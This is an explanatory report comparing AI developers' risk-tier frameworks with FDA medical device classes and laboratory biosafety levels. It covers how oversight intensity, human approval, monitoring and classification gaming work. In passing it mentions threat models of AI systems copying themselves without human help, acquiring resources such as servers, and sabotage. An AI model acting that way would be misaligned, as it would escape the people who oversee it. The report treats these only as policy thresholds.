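# What medical device classes and biosafety levels teach about scaling AI oversight

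## What risk tiers are and why AI oversight uses them

A risk tier is a category of systems that face the same oversight requirements. Regulators use tiers to apply the most testing, security and review to the systems that could do the most harm. Medical device regulators sort products into classes, so a pacemaker faces more scrutiny than a bandage. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the pathogens they handle. AI developers and lawmakers have borrowed the idea, especially for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents.

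*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a tier also has to specify in advance which safeguards and responses apply to the systems in it. The paper sketches four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. If no safeguard can bring a system's risk down to an acceptable level, the developer should not release it.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes this definition from safety engineering and applies it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A model's ability to write working malware is a hazard even if nobody has yet asked the model for any.

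*Exposure* describes who and what a hazard could reach. The term comes from disaster planning, where PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* applies it to people, housing and infrastructure in hazard-prone places. A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses exposes few people while ten testers use it, and many more once a pharmacy chain installs it.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and some industries quantify it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators divide a continuous quantity, the risk of death to a member of the public, into three bands. They treat a risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million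 as broadly acceptable, with the third band in between.

*Capability* is what a system is able to do, and a *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a system enters a higher tier. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats (quoted by the evaluation group METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Risk depends on capability, but also on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Most AI tiers still sort by capability because developers can test for it more easily than they can estimate risk.

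*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. OpenAI's early scale, which METR reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), started with a model that takes single actions on explicit instruction. The next grade was a model that can chain many actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server. Such grades describe what a model could do alone, not how much of that a user permits. The same model can draft one email for approval or run a mailbox overnight.

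*Oversight intensity* is how much testing, security, monitoring, human approval and outside review a system must have. A chess program might need none of these, while a model that could help build a weapon might need all of them.

### How tiers came into AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018, and required nothing. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, including Claude 2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain themselves without human help. Anthropic defined catastrophe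 as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

Anthropic acknowledged a gap in the biological analogy: the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

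OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Lawmakers were developing rules at the same time. Anthropic had credited policy proposals already emerging in the UK, the EU and the US. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI into risk categories and puts heavier duties on the largest general-purpose models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company frameworks in turn as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

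### What a tier can make stricter

The intensity of oversight depends on several instruments, and a regulator or developer can tighten each one separately. The table gives a lighter and a stricter setting for eight of them. Most of the settings come from Anthropic's 2023 policy and its successor, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The settings for human approval and incident reporting draw on definitions in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The last row follows OpenAI's distinction between "High" and "Critical" capabilities.

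| Instrument | Lighter setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer checks for early signs of dangerous abilities | Expert testers playing the attacker must find no risk of catastrophe |
| Security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Keeps out opportunistic thieves | Keeps out most non-state attackers and makes theft costly even for states |
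| Access limits | Anyone who accepts the usage policy | Only vetted users get past certain filters |
| Monitoring | Software flags harmful requests and answers | Several layers of detection, with deadlines for responding when users get round the safeguards |
| Human approval of actions | People inspect the system's actions afterwards | A person approves each action before the system carries it out |
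| Outside review | Partners test the model | Independent experts examine the developer's whole risk analysis and publish their view |
| Incident reporting | Users can report harmful outputs to the developer | The developer must document failures and share them outside the company |
| Power to halt | Release waits for adequate safeguards | Development needs adequate safeguards too |

In Anthropic's first policy, each level added requirements to those of the level below. Companies have adopted some measures more widely than others. All twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 comparison included deployment safeguards and eleven included security for model weights, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

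Some oversight measures also stop working well when a regulator requires more of them, and human approval is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to defer to automated systems and can decide only so fast, so one employee who must approve thousands of actions an hour will probably approve them without properly checking them.

### Why a few tiers

Without tiers, a regulator could either apply one rule to every system or raise requirements continuously as risk increases.

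If one standard covered all AI systems, it would either waste expert reviewers' time on chess programs or be too weak for a system that might help someone build a weapon. Those experts are scarce even inside the leading companies. Anthropic at first repeated its comprehensive assessments after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model, but extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The shortage is worse outside the companies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that broad external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could do more to help create some.

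Broad oversight burdens developers too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers cutoffs based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cutoff at 10²⁴ operations, below what frontier models used at the time, would be the most cautious option, but it may burden developers unnecessarily.

A smooth scale is fairer in principle, but it would require a trustworthy risk figure for every system, and Koessler and colleagues judge present estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Tiers require much less precision, since the evaluator only has to determine which side of a line a system falls on. An error of a few points matters only if the system is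 close to the line. Many safeguards, such as independent review, are also hard to supply in small increments.

Tiers also make oversight more predictable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize a convenient answer about how much risk is acceptable, a temptation when an expensive model is ready for sale. Knowing the next tier's requirements also gives engineers time to build the safeguards. Anthropic planned from the start to use future ASLs to guide its security spending, and in 2026 it still counted this pressure to prepare among its policy's successes, though this was the company's assessment of its own policy.

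Enforcement also needs clear thresholds, because an inspector can compare a test result with a published threshold far more easily than she can judge whether a company took care "in proportion to the risk". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models therefore asks signatories to define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds.

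Risk tiers should also make companies easier to compare, but so far they mostly haven't. Caputo and colleagues found that existing schemes differ and are sometimes incompatible, which makes it hard to tell how much each developer adds to the total risk. They also point out that companies set their own cutoffs where no regulator has stepped in. Koessler and colleagues think it would be more legitimate for regulators to set them.

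### What tiers cost

Suppose a regulator scores systems from 0 to 100 for dangerous ability and draws a single line at 50. Systems at 51 and 99 then face identical requirements, while systems at 49 and 51 face very different ones, even though tests may not be able to tell them apart. Adding lines would make each jump in requirements smaller and the systems within each tier more alike. But each new line could also be disputed, and with enough lines the regulator would effectively have a smooth scale again, which requires exact measurement.

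Besides seeming unfair, the jump between tiers can distort incentives. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, and Williams and Freund report that the company admitted this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. That incentive is strongest when the evidence is weak. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. This was a sensible, though voluntary, way to soften the jump, because the company did part of the higher tier's work without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

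A ladder also works poorly when systems differ in more than one respect. A model may be expert in biology but poor at working alone, and a single number for the whole model can't capture both facts. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own scheme. In October 2024 it stopped applying the term ASL to models and kept it for groups of safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to particular capabilities. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models of the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By 2026 it was using ASLs only for safeguards on existing models, and it called specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". For those levels it now prefers to ask for a safety argument, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

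This experience is evidence more against fixed lists written years ahead than against tiers. Anthropic's 2026 policy still names capability thresholds and sets out planned safeguards for each. But the flexible version loses some of what made tiers attractive. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate. That would require the scarce reviewers whose workload tiers were supposed to reduce.

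### The work of building a tier system

This report starts with medical device classes and biosafety levels because device regulators and laboratories have long experience of sorting by danger. It then covers the tasks facing anyone who builds a tier system for AI. They must first choose whether to classify the model, its autonomy or its use. They must then decide what oversight each tier requires, check that it is in place, draw the boundaries between tiers and settle disputes about them. They also need to prevent classification gaming, in which a company changes a product, its description or its test results to land in a lower tier without lowering the risk. Finally, because AI systems change after their first classification, they must move systems to a higher tier when those systems gain capabilities, and decide when a lower tier or a lighter set of requirements is safe.

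## How medical devices are classified and what each class requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes, from Class I for the lowest risk to Class III for the highest. Congress created the classes in 1976. Before then, the states regulated devices, as Stern notes in *The Regulation of Medical AI* (2022). A manufacturer follows these steps in a fixed order: it determines whether its product is a device, states what the product is for, finds the class for that purpose, and meets the requirements of that class.

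### Deciding whether a product is a device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose. An instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease (Sarata, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, 2023). (A product that works mainly through chemical action in the body is a drug.) The same software can therefore count as a device or not, depending on what its maker intends it to do. Software that transcribes a doctor's notes would probably need no FDA review, but if it also suggested diagnoses, FDA could regulate that function as a device (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, 2025).

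In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions: software for running a hospital, for healthy living unrelated to disease, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. The Act also excluded some decision-support software, which advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for the advice. This exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or raw signals such as heart traces. FDA may also choose not to enforce its requirements for products that are technically devices but pose little risk, such as medication reminders.

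Much AI is excluded at this step, before anyone has assessed how dangerous it is. General-purpose chatbots are outside FDA's remit, even though a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, cited by MedTech Dive, found that nearly a quarter of the users surveyed had turned to a language model for mental health. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Even the strictest class doesn't apply to a product that never enters the system, which gives companies a reason to make only wellness claims.

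### From intended use to class

A device manufacturer has to state its product's intended use, meaning its general purpose, and its indications for use, meaning the particular patients, conditions and settings. FDA has classified more than 1,700 generic types of device and grouped them into 16 medical specialties. Each type has a regulation that describes its purpose and gives its class, so the manufacturer looks for the type that matches its product. A clinical mercury thermometer, for instance, is in Class II. So is 23andMe's genetic test for an inherited tendency to form blood clots, which belongs to the type "genetic health risk assessment system". A manufacturer that can't find a match can ask FDA for a formal answer.

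FDA judges each type of device once and applies the result to later products of that type, rather than calculating a risk score for each product. This takes little effort and is predictable, but it works only for products that resemble earlier ones.

| Class | Examples | Requirements | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Elastic bandages, bedpans | General controls | 47% |
| II (moderate risk) | Powered wheelchairs, some pregnancy tests | General and special controls | 43% |
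| III (high risk) | Pacemakers, breast implants | General controls and premarket approval | 10% |

These shares come from an FDA page for consumers and are not a recent count, since an older, archived copy of the page also gives 47%. They still look about right. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* lists 572 exempt types in Class I, or 74% of the class, which implies roughly 770 Class I types, about 45% of the total. Exempt types can be sold without first notifying FDA. FDA's figures for the exempt share of Class I conflict, since the consumer page gives 95% rather than 74%.

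According to *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization*, 99% of the devices that FDA reviews are in Class II, which ranges from surgical gloves to knee replacements. Most Class I products never come up for review, and Class III products are rare. How well the system works therefore depends heavily on how well it handles Class II.

*General controls* apply to every device. The manufacturer must register its premises, list the product, follow good manufacturing practice, label the product properly, and report injuries and malfunctions. The FDA can also require recalls and ban a device. Most Class I products are subject only to these controls.

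*Special controls* are requirements that FDA writes for a particular type of device. They can include performance standards, patient registries, special labels, surveillance after sale, or data that FDA wants to see before sale. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* says a device belongs in Class II if general controls alone are insufficient and enough is known to write special controls that would be sufficient. A device that has never hurt anyone can therefore end up in Class III because nobody yet knows which requirements would make it safe. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when listing safeguards for future models.

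*Premarket approval* is more like a safety argument than a checklist. The manufacturer has to show, with valid scientific evidence from human trials, that its device is safe and effective for the intended use. However, FDA let some Class III device types that predate the 1976 law reach the market through a lighter process until it settled their class. It began a programme to finish that work only in 2009, 33 years after the law, according to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*.

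### The three routes to market

Most devices that need FDA's permission get it through *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Only a small percentage of these applications need clinical data. Because the comparison is relative, a new device can be only as trustworthy as its predicate. A cleared device can also become a predicate, so small differences can add up along a chain of devices.

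A device without a predicate starts in Class III. According to Sarata, this classification is automatic, whatever the device's risk, for any type that was not on the market before 1976 and is not equivalent to a type FDA has already placed in a lower class. A harmless new device therefore starts in the same class as a pacemaker, and its maker has to show that it needs less regulation.

A company can use *De Novo classification* to show that a new type of device belongs in Class I or II. Congress introduced the procedure in 1997, but until 2012 a company had to file a 510(k) application and have FDA reject it before it could apply. The company recommends a class and, for Class II, drafts the special controls and explains how they would make the device acceptably safe. If FDA agrees, the decision creates a new device type, and the product can serve as a predicate for later devices. The first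 company therefore pays to work out the requirements, and its competitors can then use the cheaper 510(k) route.

If FDA does not accept that lighter controls are enough, the device needs premarket approval. Stern describes this as the most rigorous route and associates it with longer delays for the first company to market a new kind of device.

| Route | Evidence | FDA's target for review | Standard fee, fiscal year 2026 |
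|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with a predicate, usually without a clinical study | 90 days | $26,067 |
| De Novo classification | Proof that general or special controls are enough, sometimes with clinical data | 150 days | $173,782 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical studies of the device itself | 180 days, or 320 if an outside panel advises | $579,272 |

The fees are for the year that ended in September 2026. FDA resets them every October, but the proportions stay the same because the law fixes the De Novo fee at 30% of the premarket approval fee and the 510(k) fee at 4.5%. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fees for these applications. The review targets exclude the time a company takes to answer FDA's questions. The law allows 120 days for De Novo requests, which is less than the target FDA has agreed with industry. None of these figures includes the time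 and money a company spends on clinical trials, which is often the larger difference between the routes.

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected proposals to model AI policy on this system. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) suggests that FDA-style premarket notification could be instructive for AI of limited risk, but acknowledges that it could also slow or discourage development.

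FDA's treatment of novelty is harder to copy. By default, FDA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer of anything new. Under the AI companies' frameworks, a model generally moves up a tier when tests show, or cannot rule out, that it has reached a capability threshold. Applying FDA's default to frontier AI would be awkward because almost every new model can do something that no earlier model could. A strict reading would put every release in the top tier, but if regulators read "substantially equivalent" generously, each release would pass as a slightly better version of the last. Devices mostly avoid this problem because new ones, such as wheelchairs, are usually very similar to older ones.

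### The EU's rules and the international matrix

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* gives electrocardiographs, which record heart traces, as an example of Class IIa, and infusion pumps as an example of Class IIb. A manufacturer finds its device's class by applying 22 rules in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The rules are based on features such as how far a device enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it delivers energy or drugs. If more than one rule fits, the strictest applies. Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves. For higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has designated to do the checking.

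This method doesn't require a predicate, so a product isn't placed in a higher class just because it is new. The drawback is that the rules must be written to cover products that nobody has made yet.

Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I, which in practice includes little software that helps to diagnose or treat anyone.

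In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes FDA and the European Commission, published a different scheme for software that is a medical device in its own right. It categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how the software's output is used, with Category IV having the greatest impact on patients. Software *informs* if its output gives background that will not trigger action soon. It *drives* a decision if its output guides the next step in diagnosis or treatment. It *treats or diagnoses* if a person or another machine will act on the output immediately or in the near term.

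| Condition | Informs | Drives | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Regulators can use the categories as a common vocabulary, and EU guidance on software relates them to Rule 11. The categories are not legal classes and impose no requirements of their own.

### One heart program under each scheme

Suppose a company makes software for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The basic version summarises a week of heart recordings and counts the irregular beats, and a doctor reads the summary at the next appointment. An advisory version also recommends a blood thinner and a dose, which the doctor can accept or reject. An autonomous version orders the drug and adjusts the dose without a doctor's approval. Blood thinners prevent strokes but can cause fatal bleeding, so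 giving too little or too much is dangerous.

The table gives the likely results if regulators treat the condition as "serious". They could place a real product differently.

| Scheme | Basic version informs | Advisory version recommends | Autonomous version acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classes | Class II, by 510(k) clearance | Class III until a De Novo decision moves it to Class II, unless it has a predicate | Class III, with premarket approval unless FDA accepts special controls |
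| EU Rule 11, read literally | Class IIa or higher | Class III | Class III |
| EU Rule 11, read with the guidance | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIb |
| International matrix | Category I | Category II | Category III |

In the US, the basic version is a device even though it only provides information, because it analyses a heart signal. It would be easy to clear, since FDA has already cleared plenty of software that detects irregular rhythms. Those products could not serve as predicates for the advisory version, because choosing a drug is a different intended use. The company could look for a predicate among drug-dose calculators. If it found none, it would need a De Novo decision. The autonomous version removes the doctor who might catch a bad dose, so the company would struggle to argue that the risk is only moderate.

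US law has no scale of autonomy for medical devices. Acting alone matters because it changes the intended use and leaves the product without a predicate. This can produce odd results. A program that took an existing diagnosis from the patient's record, recommended a drug from published guidelines and showed the doctor its reasons might qualify for the decision-support exclusion. It would then not be a device, although it recommends treatment and the basic version only counts heartbeats.

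Rule 11 has nearly the opposite weakness. Its text classifies software mainly by how much harm a decision could do and gives little weight to who makes it. A wrong dose of blood thinner can kill whether a doctor or a program orders it, so a literal reading puts the advisory and autonomous versions in the same class. That reading could even put the basic version there, since a missed irregular rhythm can lead to a stroke. The EU guidance reduces this problem by using the matrix's distinction between informing, driving and treating.

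The matrix is the only one of the three in which the category depends directly on autonomy, rising by one with each step. The category also depends on how serious regulators judge the condition to be. If they decided that atrial fibrillation is "critical" because of the strokes it causes, every version would move up a category, and under the EU guidance the autonomous version would reach Class III. The matrix covers only standalone software. If the program triggered shocks from an implanted defibrillator, regulators would classify it with the defibrillator, which is Class III in both the US and the EU.

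### AI-enabled devices in 2026

FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices grew from 950 in August 2024 to more than 1,250 in July 2025, according to Sandalow and colleagues. By autumn 2026 it had more than 1,500. In the 2025 count, 77% were for radiology and 9% for the heart and blood vessels. The Congressional Research Service reports that these devices have most often been Class II and that most came through 510(k) clearance. They typically use predictive models, which do one narrow job, such as measuring a tumour on a scan. Such a product fits the 1976 system because it has a stable intended use and usually a predicate.

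Generative AI is harder to fit into the device classes because it takes open-ended questions and gives varying answers. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices. She was speaking after FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026.

One company's announcement seems to contradict her. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. But FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a more modest product, a prescription app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A health professional sets the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets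 and the rules for adjusting the dose, and the software calculates each instruction from those settings. Patients can report their readings by voice or text. The summary mentions a "conversation service" but no language model.

In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, infers that a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules work out the dose. It thinks this is why FDA accepted a 510(k) application, though it could not confirm that UpDoc's announcement referred to this clearance. If the inference is right, both accounts can be true, because the product contains a language model but the function FDA reviewed does not depend on one to choose a dose.

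The UpDoc case also shows how light the requirements for the middle class can be. The app's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system. FDA reviewed usability tests and software documentation but required no clinical study. The app falls under a regulation for lung-function calculators. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December, 85 days later.

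FDA has granted breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up promising devices, to several other generative products that it has not authorised. These include a patient-facing application from RecovryAI and features from Aidoc that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A pilot called TEMPO also lets some companies collect data from real patients while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

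FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 proposes a new way to rate the risk of generative AI functions, using a grid with two axes (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The activity axis runs from giving non-directive information to directing the user to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The other axis rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice about adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is "just information". Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The three heart programs would spread out along the activity axis, much as they do in the international matrix.

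A chatbot's position on the grid can also change during use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes FDA's concern that a conversation may begin with general information and become steadily more directive. A class based on stated intended use is poorly suited to such a product, because the maker's description may stop being true partway through a conversation.

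FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The argument is sound if the monitoring happens. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

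The grid does not yet change what FDA requires of any device. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the grid maps onto Classes I to III. FDA received hundreds of comments, Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

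## How laboratories match containment to pathogens

A medical device has a single class, based on both the product and its stated purpose. Laboratories rank the danger and the precautions separately. *Risk groups* rank pathogens by the harm they can do, and *biosafety levels* (BSLs) rank the containment used when working with them. A pathogen in Risk Group 3 doesn't always need a BSL-3 laboratory, though people often assume it does because both scales run from 1 to 4. This mistake was common enough that the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote its guidance in 2020 partly to correct it.

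### Two scales with the same numbers

Risk Group 1 contains microbes that do not make healthy adults ill. Pathogens in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Groups 3 and 4 contain pathogens that cause serious or lethal disease, but vaccines or treatments may exist for those in Group 3 and usually do not for those in Group 4. In the US definitions, which Stony Brook University sets out for its staff, pathogens in both groups pose a high risk to the individual, but the risk to the community is low to moderate for Group 3 and high for Group 4.

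Biosafety specialists tried other numbers of tiers before settling on four. A 1965 scheme had eight hazard classes for pathogens, from A to H, and three classes of laboratory. In 1969 the researcher Wedum proposed four levels of risk, which US and international bodies later adopted (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*).

Because the ranking accounts for vaccines and treatments, a new vaccine could move a pathogen to a lower group even if the pathogen hasn't changed. Authorities can also disagree. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranked West Nile virus differently from the main US biosafety manual until it changed its own rules to match (NIH, 2024).

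Biosafety levels apply to "projects or activities", according to *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The table combines descriptions from ASPR's *Biosafety Levels* and the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated or sealed enclosure that keeps infectious material away from the user.

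| Level | Suitable work | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, no food or drink, regular decontamination | Gloves, nothing special | Surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Pathogens of moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme | Biosafety cabinet for anything that may splash or create aerosols (fine airborne particles) | Sinks, eyewash stations, self-closing doors that lock |
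| BSL-3 | Pathogens that can kill people who inhale them | Controlled access, secure transport of live samples | Biosafety cabinet for all work with live pathogens, respirators where necessary | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Deadly pathogens without a vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily safety inspections | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

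Each biosafety level adds to the requirements of the one below. The lower levels mostly require good habits, which a laboratory can adopt quickly. The upper levels require special buildings, so an institution has to decide years ahead what it might want to study.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft of new US biosafety rules, describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent". Researchers often work with Group 3 pathogens at BSL-3, but they may need more or less protection depending on what they do with the pathogen and whether they have modified it. Anthropic's early AI Safety Levels could cause similar confusion because they used one number to describe both a model and its safeguards.

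### The six-step risk assessment

US laboratories choose a level with the help of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with NIH. Its editors argue that no single document could cover every combination of risk and precaution. They therefore treat risk assessment of each planned piece of work as the manual's core principle. The assessment has six steps:

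1. The laboratory identifies the hazards of the pathogen, such as how it infects people, how ill they become and whether treatment exists. The risk group is a convenient summary of these facts.
2. It identifies the hazards of the procedures. Needles, animals, large volumes and anything that creates aerosols all add risk.
3. It selects a biosafety level and any extra precautions, for instance respirators in a BSL-2 room.
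4. It reviews these choices with a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. It checks that the staff are proficient and that the safety equipment works.
6. It revisits the assessment regularly, and repeats it if the work changes.

People skip the second step when they choose a biosafety level from the risk group alone. That step matters because many infections come from procedures that seem uneventful. Staff usually notice a needlestick, a splash or an animal bite, but aerosols may account for up to 80% of reported laboratory infections, according to Stony Brook.

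SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows how much the containment a pathogen needs can depend on the procedure. A hospital laboratory that tests a patient's swab handles a small amount of virus. A research laboratory that cultures the virus produces much more of it, so an accident is more likely to infect someone. CDC guidance allowed routine diagnostic testing at BSL-2 but, according to the research training provider CITI Program, called for cultures to be handled in a BSL-3 laboratory with BSL-3 practices. The virus is in the same risk group in both laboratories, so a rule that tied the level to the risk group would have either restricted mass testing to the few hospitals with BSL-3 laboratories or let researchers grow the virus with too little protection.

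New pathogens may not have a risk group, which makes the first step harder. NIH's draft warns assessors not to assume that an unlisted pathogen belongs in Group 1. If an organism combines genetic material from several sources, assessors must consider the highest risk group among those sources and initially assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host. These rules, like FDA's default of Class III for new devices, put the burden of proof on whoever wants lighter requirements.

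### Who chooses the level

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, first assesses the risks and proposes the containment. An *institutional biosafety committee* then makes its own assessment, examines the facilities and staff training, and decides whether the work may start. Under NIH's draft, the committee would need at least five members, including two who represent the local community and have no other connection to the institution. If the institution works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, the committee would also have to include a biosafety officer. Members could not vote on their own projects, and an approval would last at most three years.

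A local committee knows things that a distant regulator doesn't, such as whether the ventilation is reliable and whether a particular team is careful. But most of its members may work for the institution that wants the grant. Outside members reduce this conflict of interest, as do published minutes, which NIH has required since June 2025, but they don't remove it.

Under the draft, NIH would decide the most uncertain cases itself. A committee could not approve work on a new pathogen that has no established risk group or recommended containment until NIH had set the containment level. NIH would also have to approve the first request to handle a given Group 3 or Group 4 pathogen with less containment than usual. The committee could require more protection than NIH does, but not less. For a few kinds of work, the draft sets a minimum level in advance, including "enhanced" BSL-3 for certain altered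 H5N1 influenza viruses. Scientists have long disputed how these viruses should be contained.

The draft would let one committee member approve lower-risk work, such as research on unmodified Group 2 pathogens. The current rules do not allow this, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The change should leave the full committee more time for dangerous projects, provided that whoever sorts the applications recognises which ones are dangerous. In its comments to NIH, ABSA International (2026) supported stronger committees but asked the agency to check whether the new policy would duplicate or contradict existing rules.

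### How much of this is law

The CDC manual is only advice. Its editors write that it is "not intended to be a regulatory document", though they acknowledge that some people use it as one.

The *NIH Guidelines*, which require biosafety committees, are a condition of funding, and an institution that breaks them can lose its grants. They apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that NIH supports, so they may not cover a project on an unmodified pathogen, even a deadly one.

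The Select Agent Regulations are federal law and govern who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. They apply to private companies as well as universities. A private laboratory that takes no federal money and avoids the listed agents is therefore under much less federal biosafety control than a university doing the same work.

This arrangement would not transfer easily to AI. The US government can influence most university biologists by attaching conditions to their grants, but the leading AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. To impose similar conditions on them, the government would have to use its purchasing contracts or pass a law.

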